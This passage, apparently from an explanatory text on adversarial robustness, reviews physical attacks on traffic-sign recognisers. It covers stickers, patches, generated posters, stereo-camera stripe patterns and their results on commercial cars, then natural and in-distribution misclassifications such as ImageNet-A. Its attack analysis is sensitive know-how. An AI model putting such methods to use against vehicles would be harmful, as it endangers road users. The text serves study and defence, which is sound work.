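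They trained the classifier themselves on 17 common American signs, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 91%. With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the attack succeeded in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at various angles. Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering succeeded in 10 of 15. They also filmed the sign with black and white stickers from a car approaching from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled every sampled frame of an unaltered sign correctly.

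Two details make these results less impressive. The wrong label sometimes scored only slightly higher than the right one. In one photograph, the classifier gave 37% to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the rate at which the classifier gave the intended wrong label fell to 70%, although it still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases.

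In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a printable sticker to work anywhere in any picture, rather than on a particular object. They did this by averaging over background images and positions as well as rotations and sizes. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 classified an image of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the network classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

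Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a model has to choose one label for a photograph that may show several things, so it learns to find the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at random in the same way, was much less effective. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that the researchers had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

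This attack uses a visible patch, but many systems run with nobody checking each input, and people who do notice the patch may take it for art. Because the patch does not depend on the scene, one person can make it and others can download and print it.

### From a cropped picture to a moving car

A car needs a detector rather than just a classifier, because it must first find the sign in the frame and draw a box around it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested signs made by the sticker researchers on two widely used detectors, and both still detected them. The paper argues that detectors are harder to fool because they place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern has to work under many different crops. In a follow-up two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), some of the same researchers reported that a detector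 had missed one of their printed stop signs throughout a video. The detector still found two others, although all three patterns had worked digitally.

These were still detectors that researchers could download and study. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test on commercial systems. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from among the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

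Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, called RP2, SIB and FTE. All three had already transferred between academic models in the physical world. RP2 is a later version of the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. The carmakers don't publish their models, so the researchers generated each attack on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

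The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it worked on all three drives. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that also recognised speed limits. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

The published rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. RP2, with the lowest rate of the three (18.9%), produced one of the two successes. FTE had a published rate of 89.8% and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it worked on none of these four.

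Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. Poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures, since the rebuilt versions scored close to or above the published rates in a check against the original setups. Each combination was tested in only three drives, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three about 6% of the time, so any single combination might have failed by chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the failure of all 28. If each combination had even a 10% chance of success per drive, and the drives were independent, the probability of 84 failures in 84 drives would be about 1 in 7,000.

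The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly due to different measures of success. The original papers mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. A car keeps track of signs from one frame to the next, so an attack can succeed in some frames and still fail over the whole drive.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a sign detection in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if it were there, for example by displaying the speed limit as they passed. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, however long that took.

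To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. Suppose there are $k$ such moments on the approach, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 20$, the chance of hiding the sign is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, while the chance of faking one is almost 100%. Even a weak attack with $p = 0.1$ would fake a sign 88% of the time. Hiding a sign on half of all drives would require a $p$ of almost 0.97.

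Successive moments are correlated, because the same stickers in the same light tend to keep working or keep failing. This makes hiding easier than the formula predicts and faking harder. If all the moments had the same outcome, both would succeed 90% of the time. The two combinations that worked on every drive are more consistent with correlated moments than with independent ones.

Wang and colleagues built a more detailed version of the calculation, in which the success rate varies with distance and $k$ depends on the car's speed. They applied it to printed attacks on stop signs, measured outdoors at up to 30 metres. The second and third columns of the table show results for each attack against the detector it was made for, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

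| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success per drive, with memory | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

In transfer tests on six other detectors, the average success rate per frame was 39.1%, but the estimated success rate per drive was only 12.6%. The version of SIB that fakes signs had an estimated transfer success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the version that hides them.

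The number of moments also depends on speed, so the tests may have favoured the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, it takes less than 4. If a car needs a full second to register a sign, an attack with $p = 0.9$ would hide the sign on about 9% of slow approaches but about 68% of fast ones. However, the cars with memory needed at most one second, and if they can register a sign in a tenth of a second, they get 37 chances even on the fast approach.

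Memory cannot fully explain why the 28 attacks failed, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor. They could not look inside the systems, so they do not know why one car's stop-sign function was so much weaker than the rest.

### Signs that are not there

If memory makes signs easy to fake, attackers should succeed more often by creating fake signs than by hiding real ones. The best evidence is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025). They used an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign. The paper reported a 97% success rate on two commercial cars, with ten drives per scenario.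 The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning where no such sign existed.

Ma and colleagues moved each car away after every drive and made sure its memory was clear, so a success on one drive could not affect the next. Their tests with ordinary detectors show how memory can make a mediocre attack effective. At night, their false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames, but by the formula above, five independent moments at that rate would fake a sign 96% of the time.

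The newer attack also transfers better, so the difference between 6.67% and 97% should not be attributed to memory alone. In a simulation with eight detectors, the newer attack succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, while the faking version of SIB managed 17.0% and did well only on the detector it was made for. The cars also differed, and two cars is a small sample. The 97% was measured from what appeared on the display on a sunny afternoon. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where a car made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs.

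Such a poster counts as an adversarial example only if people see that it is not a traffic sign. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether various images contained a real sign. For the team's own posters, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. So the detectors were wrong by most viewers' judgment.

Some attacks on cameras need no optimisation against a model. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in a left and a right image and measuring how far apart the two positions are. Identical stripes can produce several plausible matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control these mistakes. On one popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of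 the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving system.

The patterns affected conventional matching algorithms as well as neural networks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so a better-trained model would not necessarily remove it.

### Whether a defaced sign is inside the specification

The carmaker's specification requires a "fully visible" stop sign, and it is not obvious whether a sign with four stickers on it qualifies.

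If the specified domain requires a sign to be fully visible, a strict reading excludes any sign that is partly covered. That rules out the attack, but also signs with bird droppings, a patch of rust or a football club's sticker, and a car that could not handle those would be of little use in a city. Eykholt and colleagues illustrate this by placing a photograph of their own altered sign beside one of a real stop sign with graffiti. On a lenient reading, a sign is fully visible if people can read it at a glance. Both photographed signs then meet the declared conditions, and the model misclassifies one of them.

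A numerical limit would make the specification's wording precise, but it would not exclude adversarial stickers. If the specification allowed stickers on up to a tenth of the surface, it would admit both harmless and optimised ones, because the pattern matters rather than the area. Attackers can also work around such limits. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put patches along the edge of the sign and left the central symbol clear. They report success rates of up to 90% on sign classifiers, though they did not test commercial cars. They also note that other attacks imitate rust, snow and shadows, all of which occur on ordinary signs. An attacker can also use a projector, which leaves the sign's surface untouched.

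The other senses of "inside" don't settle the question either. Like the digitally altered photograph, the frame has a valid format but lies outside the model scope. Defaced signs as a group are probably in the training distribution, because a large enough set of street photographs will include some graffiti, but this particular arrangement of stickers may not be. Later sections return to rewriting the specification to exclude defaced signs.

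False signs reveal a different gap in the carmaker's specification. It covers only frames that show a stop sign, so it excludes a frame with a misleading poster and no sign. It also excludes most frames on any journey, because they contain no stop sign, even though the recogniser still has to process them.

### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised the best-known objection to this work in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign has little reason to use optimised stickers, because they can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work on every model, in any light and from any viewing angle, and take no knowledge of machine learning. The wind also blows signs over already.

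Some of the researchers who raised this objection had developed attacks themselves. Gilmer co-wrote the patch paper, and Goodfellow had devised the fast gradient sign method. They accepted that attackers exist. Spammers, for instance, have altered their messages for decades to get past filters, but they write whatever works instead of making imperceptible changes to a random message. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. They concluded that defences against tiny perturbations lacked a good security justification, especially if they made a model worse on unaltered signs.

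One reply is that a missing sign affects human drivers, who may report it, while stickers that only a machine misreads could stay up for months. *SLAP* (2020) argues that even stickers are too indiscriminate, because they affect every passing car, and passengers would notice that their car had not stopped. The paper instead considers an attacker who, when a chosen vehicle approaches, projects a pattern onto the sign from any place with a clear line of sight. Gilmer and colleagues had accepted that a subtle attack might last longer and be easier to deny, but they regarded this as an advantage rather than a requirement. That seems right, because an attacker who merely wants a crash has simpler options. The reply therefore works only for an attacker who wants to pick the victim or avoid discovery.

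The objection is weaker for false signs, because an attacker can't create a speed limit by removing something. The attacker could still put up an ordinary fake sign, which would fool people and machines equally well. Ma and colleagues answer that a poster with a cartoon on it looks innocent, breaks no traffic law and can go on a van or a T-shirt. The advantage is again concealment, which matters more here because people would notice a fake 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

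The reply that matters most to the carmaker is that these errors can occur without an attacker. In *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida news service, 2026), Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo-camera research, says that such errors "can also happen naturally", and the article gives the stripes of a fence as an example. Gilmer and colleagues criticized only work that claimed to improve security, so their criticism does not rule out this argument. The argument is convincing for the stereo camera, because fences are common, but weaker for the stop sign. Nobody has shown that ordinary graffiti often makes a detector fail by chance, and the early tests with printed signs suggest that physical errors are hard to produce even on purpose. The stickers disprove the claim that the model is right on every readable sign, but they are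 little evidence against the claim that it is right on 99% of them.

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a self-driving car must be able to approach a junction safely when the stop sign is missing, even if nobody has attacked the sign. For a car that can do this, a hidden sign is no more dangerous than a fallen one. This ability doesn't protect against a false sign, which the car would have to check against another source, such as a map. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that sell sign recognition in the United States. For 12 of them, including all the brands they tested, they found no mention of any source other than the camera.

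## Unmodified photographs that models misread

Natural adversarial examples are ordinary photographs that people classify easily but models misread. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) presented in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It is named after ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs from which the landmark 2012 network learned its 1,000 classes.

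### How 81,413 dragonflies became 80

ImageNet-A was built by adversarial filtration, a method that runs a chosen model on a large pool of photographs and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. The model was ResNet-50, then a very widely used image classifier. The set covers only 200 of ImageNet's classes, chosen so that every error would be blatant, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. It leaves out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and things whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as the iPod.

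For the dragonfly class, "Natural Adversarial Examples" started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife sightings. The paper ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either network recognised the dragonfly in any crop, or gave the right answer a probability above 15%, the photograph was deleted. This left 8,925 photographs.

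Some mistakes were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs for each pair of right and wrong labels. This left 1,452 dragonfly photographs, which must have covered at least 97 different wrong labels. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked 80 photographs that were clear and showed only one class. With more time, they could have picked hundreds more.

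The whole set has 7,500 photographs. The two filtering networks fail on it by construction, so other networks' results are more informative. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, classified 2.16% correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of these classes. A ResNet-50 that the researchers retrained from scratch scored 2.17%. Natural errors therefore transfer between models, as perturbations do. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

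### What an 11% survival rate shows

About 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after filtering. The rate at which ResNet-50 misclassifies dragonflies could be higher or lower than this.

The figure could be too low because the filter deleted a photograph if any of the networks' twenty predictions was correct. A classifier normally makes one prediction from one crop, so the filter must have deleted many photographs that a single network would ordinarily misread.

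The figure could be too high because the website's users supplied the labels. A photograph might show a dragonfly as a distant speck, or the user might have labelled it wrongly. A network will rarely match the label on such a photograph, so most of them remain after filtering. It is also unknown how many of the original 81,413 photographs were clear.

The 80 hand-picked photographs give a firm minimum of about 0.1% of the download. The real figure would be roughly 3% of the download, or about 2,460 clear failures, if 400 of the 1,452 shortlisted photographs were clear and correctly labelled and the same share held among all 8,925 survivors. This is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the limit of 15 photographs per mistake makes the shortlist unrepresentative. Any such figure would apply only to dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist.

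### Snow, shovels and swimming alligators

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of failure. Networks applied some labels too broadly, using "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, and "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, for any thin radiating lines. They relied too much on colour and texture. They also treated common surroundings as evidence of an object, predicting a shovel from snow or a hummingbird from a hummingbird feeder. Some predictions were erratic, and those for different frames of a swimming alligator included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

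The errors based on surroundings fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since snow helps a model recognise shovels if most training photographs of shovels contain it. A stop-sign recogniser could similarly learn to expect signs on posts at junctions and then miss one that a road worker is holding. A photograph of that scene would meet all the carmaker's declared conditions.

It would probably not be in-distribution, and neither are the photographs in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images. A fixed network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the distance depends on the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists in each set:

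$$d = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of 0. ImageNet's own validation and test sets are about 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from each of them. The researchers concluded that the shift was large.

Some of that distance may have causes other than unusual photographs. Selecting images that one network misclassifies will change the average features that a similar network computes, even if every image comes from the original source. ImageNet-A also has 200 classes rather than 1,000, which would add to the distance if the comparison used all of ImageNet. Still, its photographs do differ from the training photographs, which tend to be simple, clear close-ups.

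The photographs in ImageNet-A are inside the declared classes but outside the training distribution, like the photograph of a stop sign in January. ImageNet-A is good evidence that a list of classes does not describe what a model can handle, but not evidence about errors on photographs like those in the training data.

### Small subjects and busy backgrounds

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that many of the failures on ImageNet-A had little to do with how the object looked. Objects in ImageNet-A were often smaller than those in ImageNet and had more cluttered or unusual surroundings. For example, most of ImageNet's stingrays are in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore. The researchers also mapped which parts of 100 photographs most influenced a network's answer. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs,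 those parts did not overlap with the object.

To test the idea, the researchers had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every photograph, then ran the networks on the contents of the boxes. A ResNet-50 that had scored 0% on the full photographs scored 25.17% on the crops. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the researchers repeated the test with the object kept at roughly its original size, and the model scored 16.94%. This suggests that removing the background accounted for about two thirds of the gain and enlargement for the rest.

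In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% without locating the object. They enlarged each photograph and kept its centre, where the subject usually is. They then tried 36 zooms per photograph and counted a success if any of them produced the right label. ResNet-50 reached 55.68%, compared with 18% for guessing. The 55.68% is an upper bound on what these zooms could achieve, since choosing the best one requires knowing the answer. A version with 324 zooms is uninformative for ImageNet-A, because a program with that many tries could name all 200 classes.

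Framing explains a good part of ImageNet-A's difficulty, but not most of it. ResNet-50 still misclassified about three-quarters of the images when a box was drawn around the object.

The carmaker's specification is also weak on object size, because it allows signs up to 60 metres away in frames 224 pixels wide. With a 50-degree field of view, a sign 0.75 metres wide is about 36 pixels wide in the frame at 5 metres but only 3 at 60 metres. People could not identify the distant sign from that frame either, so missing it is not an error by the human standard, even though the photograph meets the declared conditions. The carmaker could run the model on crops from a higher-resolution camera, or specify the sign's size in pixels instead of its distance.

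### Errors in the answer key

Some photographs in ImageNet-A are faulty, including one labelled "ambulance" that contains no ambulance. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs because they showed objects of several classes or because volunteers could not recognise the object even when they knew the label.

They also tested people on a harder set of 3,286 photographs, made from ImageNet-A by cropping away much of the background and dropping every photograph whose cropped object ResNet-50 could recognise. Two trained annotators scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best model scored 49.57% on the full set. Two other candidates had failed the entrance test on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Both annotators failed on 47 of the 600, or about 8%, so some of these photographs are hard for people too. People did better than models in 2021, but the human scores come from only two annotators.

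Ordinary ImageNet has more serious labelling problems. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 of its validation images, covering 625 classes. By their count, 37.9% of the images showed objects from more than one class, 4.3% showed none of the classes, and almost 14% had an original label that was not among the valid ones.

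With the new labels, the measured accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and another model gained 10.8 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from a scoring rule that counts any answer as correct when an image has no valid label. The strongest classifier trained on ImageNet gained nothing, probably because it had learned the original labellers' habits along with the classes.

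Filtering makes such faults more common. Suppose that 2% of the downloaded photographs have a wrong label and that a model misreads 5% of the others. Nearly all the mislabelled photographs survive the filter, because the model's answer does not match the label, and they make up

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 29\%$$

of the survivors. If a better model misreads only 0.5% of the correctly labelled photographs, the share of wrong labels among the survivors rises to about 80%. Filtering against a strong model therefore takes far more human checking than filtering against a weak one.

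### From 2% to 93%

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways to raise accuracy above 2%. Altering the training images raised it by about 5 percentage points at best, and training on attacked images lowered it slightly. Training a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A did not improve its accuracy on the remaining 20%. This is discouraging for a carmaker that hopes to fix rare errors by adding the failures to the training set, although 80% of ImageNet-A is only about 30 photographs per class.

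Better network designs and much more data worked. The table gives a selection of scores.

| Model | Main training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | about 14 million labelled images, then ImageNet | 11.4% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
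| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | ImageNet | 44.7% | Li and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captioned images from the internet | 71.3% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 10 billion captioned images | 90.5% | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 billion captioned images | 92.6% | Bolya and colleagues |

The last two scores are from *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025). Like CLIP, both models learned to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, they compare it with a short text for each class and pick the closest match, without any training on ImageNet's labels. Captions are probably not essential for high scores, since a recent network that learned from images alone scores about 87% with the addition of a simple classifier trained on ImageNet.

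The largest Perception Encoder now does better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it scores 85.4%. The comparison somewhat favours ImageNet-A, because the model chooses among 200 classes instead of 1,000 and ordinary ImageNet has the labelling faults that Kisel and colleagues found. Even so, the model does about as well as the graduate students were expected to. The smallest version, whose image network has about a twentieth as many parameters, does much worse, scoring 62.4% on ImageNet-A. A carmaker whose on-board computer can run only a small model would get much less of the improvement.

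Some of the progress may also come from newer models having trained on similar photographs. Li and colleagues warned that training images from the internet may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A, which draws on public sites such as Flickr. Even without exact copies, billions of web photographs include many of stingrays on beaches. A photograph that was far from ResNet-50's training distribution can therefore be well inside a newer model's.

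### Misleading text in a scene

Incorrect text in a photograph can mislead models that learn from captions. Text in a photograph often describes what it shows, so reading it helps a model match the photograph to its caption. Such a model might misidentify apples in a box marked "bananas", though the scene is ordinary and people are unlikely to mistake the fruit.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models that link images with text, though not every model on every task. One of their test sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories with a wrong name physically attached, for example on a sticker. Versions of CLIP adjusted to resist small perturbations classified only 31.6% of these correctly and scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary CLIP did better on both sets, so resistance to perturbations did not carry over to natural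 images. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every test.

Because someone attached these labels on purpose, the photographs are closer to physical attacks than to natural adversarial examples. However, the attacker needs no access to a model, no optimisation and no skill beyond writing. The same error can also occur by accident wherever text and objects appear together, as they do on most streets. If the carmaker builds its recogniser on a model that learned from captions, it should test the recogniser on billboards that contain the word "stop".

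Jia and colleagues also searched for descriptions, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", that led an image generator to produce animals a classifier would misidentify. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures was 38.25%. The pictures are synthetic and a green dog in clothes is an unusual input, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

### Filtering against a newer model

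A score of 92.6% on ImageNet-A does not mean that a model has few natural adversarial examples. Let $f$ be the old model used for filtering and $g$ the new one. The new model's overall error rate is

$$\Pr(g \text{ wrong}) = \Pr(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ wrong})\Pr(f \text{ wrong}) + \Pr(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ right})\Pr(f \text{ right})$$

ImageNet-A provides evidence only about $\Pr(g \text{ wrong} \mid f \text{ wrong})$, where $f$ is the old model and $g$ is the new one, because the filter removed every photograph that $f$ got right. Suppose the old model is wrong on 10% of photographs, and the new model is wrong on 7.4% of those and 1% of the rest. The new model's total error rate is then about 1.6%, and more than half of its errors are on photographs that the filter would have removed.

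Anyone with enough photographs can build a new set by filtering against the new model. A model that misclassifies a share $e$ of clear, correctly labelled photographs will fail on about $ne$ of $n$ such photographs. If all 81,413 dragonfly photographs had been clear, a model that classified 99.9% of them correctly would still have failed on about 81, enough to fill the dragonfly class again.

Taesiri and colleagues used CLIP in a similar way to build ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images. They took images from seven existing test sets, kept those that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified at all 324 zooms, and removed any with doubtful labels. The table compares CLIP with AlexNet, a network from 2012.

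| Model | ImageNet-A, filtered against ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Hard, filtered against CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.28% | 1.86% |

AlexNet, a far weaker model than CLIP, does better than CLIP on images chosen because CLIP misclassifies them. A set filtered by one model's errors is therefore a poor way to compare that model with others. The images are still hard for other models, since the best one tested on ImageNet-Hard scored only 39%. But ImageNet-Hard includes sketches and artificially corrupted images as well as unmodified photographs, and an estimated 14.7% of its labels are still wrong after two rounds of checking.

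The sets made with more recent models mostly consist of questions about pictures, instead of asking the model to name the main object. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students on a graduate course in October 2025 for questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had answered wrongly. Only about 43 of the final 235 questions (18.2%) include an image that the model has to interpret. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro later averaged about 66.9% and GPT-5.5 about 58.7%. No model scored more than 60% on fine-grained visual tasks such as counting objects.

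Those scores are a better measure of how well newer models answer questions that earlier models got wrong than of how often they misread ordinary pictures. With so few image questions, the gap between the two models could also be largely due to chance. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a newer test of visual perception, removes or rewrites questions that a model could answer without the image, and acknowledges that its final selection of questions depends on the models used for screening. A carmaker that wanted a test of this kind would have to repeat the filtering and human checking for every new version of its recogniser.

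## Errors inside the training distribution and why tests miss them

The photographs in ImageNet-A lie outside the training distribution, so collecting more varied data might prevent errors on them. This reasoning does not apply to the June photograph, which shows a street from the training region. The stop-sign recogniser misreads it but reads the same street correctly one second later. An error like this is an in-distribution adversarial example if someone finds it by searching within the training distribution. Proving that an image is one requires knowing the distribution exactly, and nobody does for photographs.

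### Objects rendered from known settings

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, got around this problem by generating every image themselves. They took 3D models of objects in 11 categories, gave them all the same plain material and background, and rendered each model 1,000 times, producing about half a million images. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, the point it is aimed at and which way up it is. Another 11 describe each of the one to four lamps. The researchers drew all these settings at random from fixed ranges, so the training set could have contained any new image whose settings fall inside those ranges.

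Their search starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. A program makes a batch of slightly different camera settings, renders them all and runs the network on each image. If the network misclassifies one, the search ends. Otherwise, the program keeps the settings that gave the right category the lowest probability and draws the next batch around them, spreading it further in the directions that worked best. The researchers limited each search to 15 rounds. They didn't use gradient methods because these worked poorly with so few numbers to adjust.

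For 71% of the images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, the search found a nearby error by varying the camera position, with an average change of 1.83%. When it varied the lamps instead, it found a nearby error for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%. The table lists all seven networks by their accuracy on new random images from the same distribution.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Camera search found an error | Lighting search found an error |
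|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, a vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |

The result is less surprising given the accuracy column. ResNet-18 was wrong on a quarter of all random images, so it would misclassify at least one of ten unrelated images 94% of the time. The search adds only that an error is usually close to the starting image. The success rate of the camera search also falls almost in step with rising accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show what the rate would be for a network that is right 99.9% of the time. Each rate comes from 200 starting images, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

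The size of the camera movements is also unclear. The camera sits between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre of the scene. If the percentages refer to the full span of each coordinate, from -8 to 8, then 1.83% is about 0.3 units. That is a small shift for a distant camera, but more than half the distance to the object for the closest one.

In this experiment, a label is correct if it matches the category of the 3D model, from any camera angle. Some views, such as a thin object seen edge-on, may be unrecognisable to people too, and a wrong label on those views is not an error if the standard is what people can recognise.

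When Madan and colleagues plotted the misclassified images by camera position, viewing direction and rotation, they found no region where the networks did especially badly. This is the most awkward finding for anyone writing a specification, because a specification could exclude the upside-down objects and odd viewpoints that people find harder, but not errors scattered evenly over the whole permitted range.

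Madan and colleagues also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates a slightly shifted view from a single picture. They found errors in both ResNet-18 and CLIP, but they acknowledge that the generated views are only approximately in-distribution.

### Two boxes of numbers

In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues found errors that low accuracy can't explain. Each input was a list of numbers, all between -10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other, so checking whether the first number was above 15 would classify every input correctly. They trained small networks on this task and attacked those with more than 99% accuracy. Unless the training set was very large, they found an error near practically every test point.

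The amount of data needed to remove the errors grew quickly with the length of the list. Lists of 100 numbers needed almost 100 times as much data as lists of 20, and for lists of 500, ten million training examples were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 made no difference for lists of 100 numbers.

A network can be almost perfect on random samples and still have such errors. Suppose a network averages 100 inputs and puts its threshold at 5 instead of 15. For a random member of the lower class, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so it reaches 5 in fewer than one sample in $10^{17}$. No realistic amount of training or testing will expose the mistake. But the network misclassifies a list in which every number is 6, which belongs to the lower class.

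"In-distribution" can mean that the sampling process could produce an input, or that it often does. The list of sixes is in-distribution only in the first sense, because in practice it would never turn up by chance. The misclassified renderings are common, since ResNet-18 gets one in every four images wrong. An engineer who worries about accidents should care much more about errors on common inputs, while an attacker who can choose the input can use both kinds.

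Madan and colleagues think the errors arise because random samples almost never fall near the true boundary between the classes, so the network has little data from which to learn where it is. In their plots for the lists of numbers, the errors form one continuous region next to the boundary instead of scattered spikes, which supports this explanation. The explanation has less support for the rendered objects, because they could not draw such plots where the boundary between two categories is hard to define.

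Networks trained on identical data can differ greatly in how many hidden errors they have, depending on their random starting weights. Madan and colleagues retrained a network for classifying lists of 20 numbers in several ways, after the search had mostly failed on the original. With freshly sampled training data, the search succeeded on only 8% of test points. With the original data but different random starting weights, it succeeded on 99%.

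### Unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, had already used rendering to look for errors, but outside the training distribution. They tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as school buses and fire trucks. The classifier was right on 83% of renderings from viewpoints common in ImageNet. When they placed and rotated the objects at random, the median accuracy across objects was 3.09%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error.

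ImageNet has few photographs of overturned buses, so these failures are more like the January stop sign than the June one. Some of the random positions were also far from the camera, where the object is tiny and people would probably fail too.

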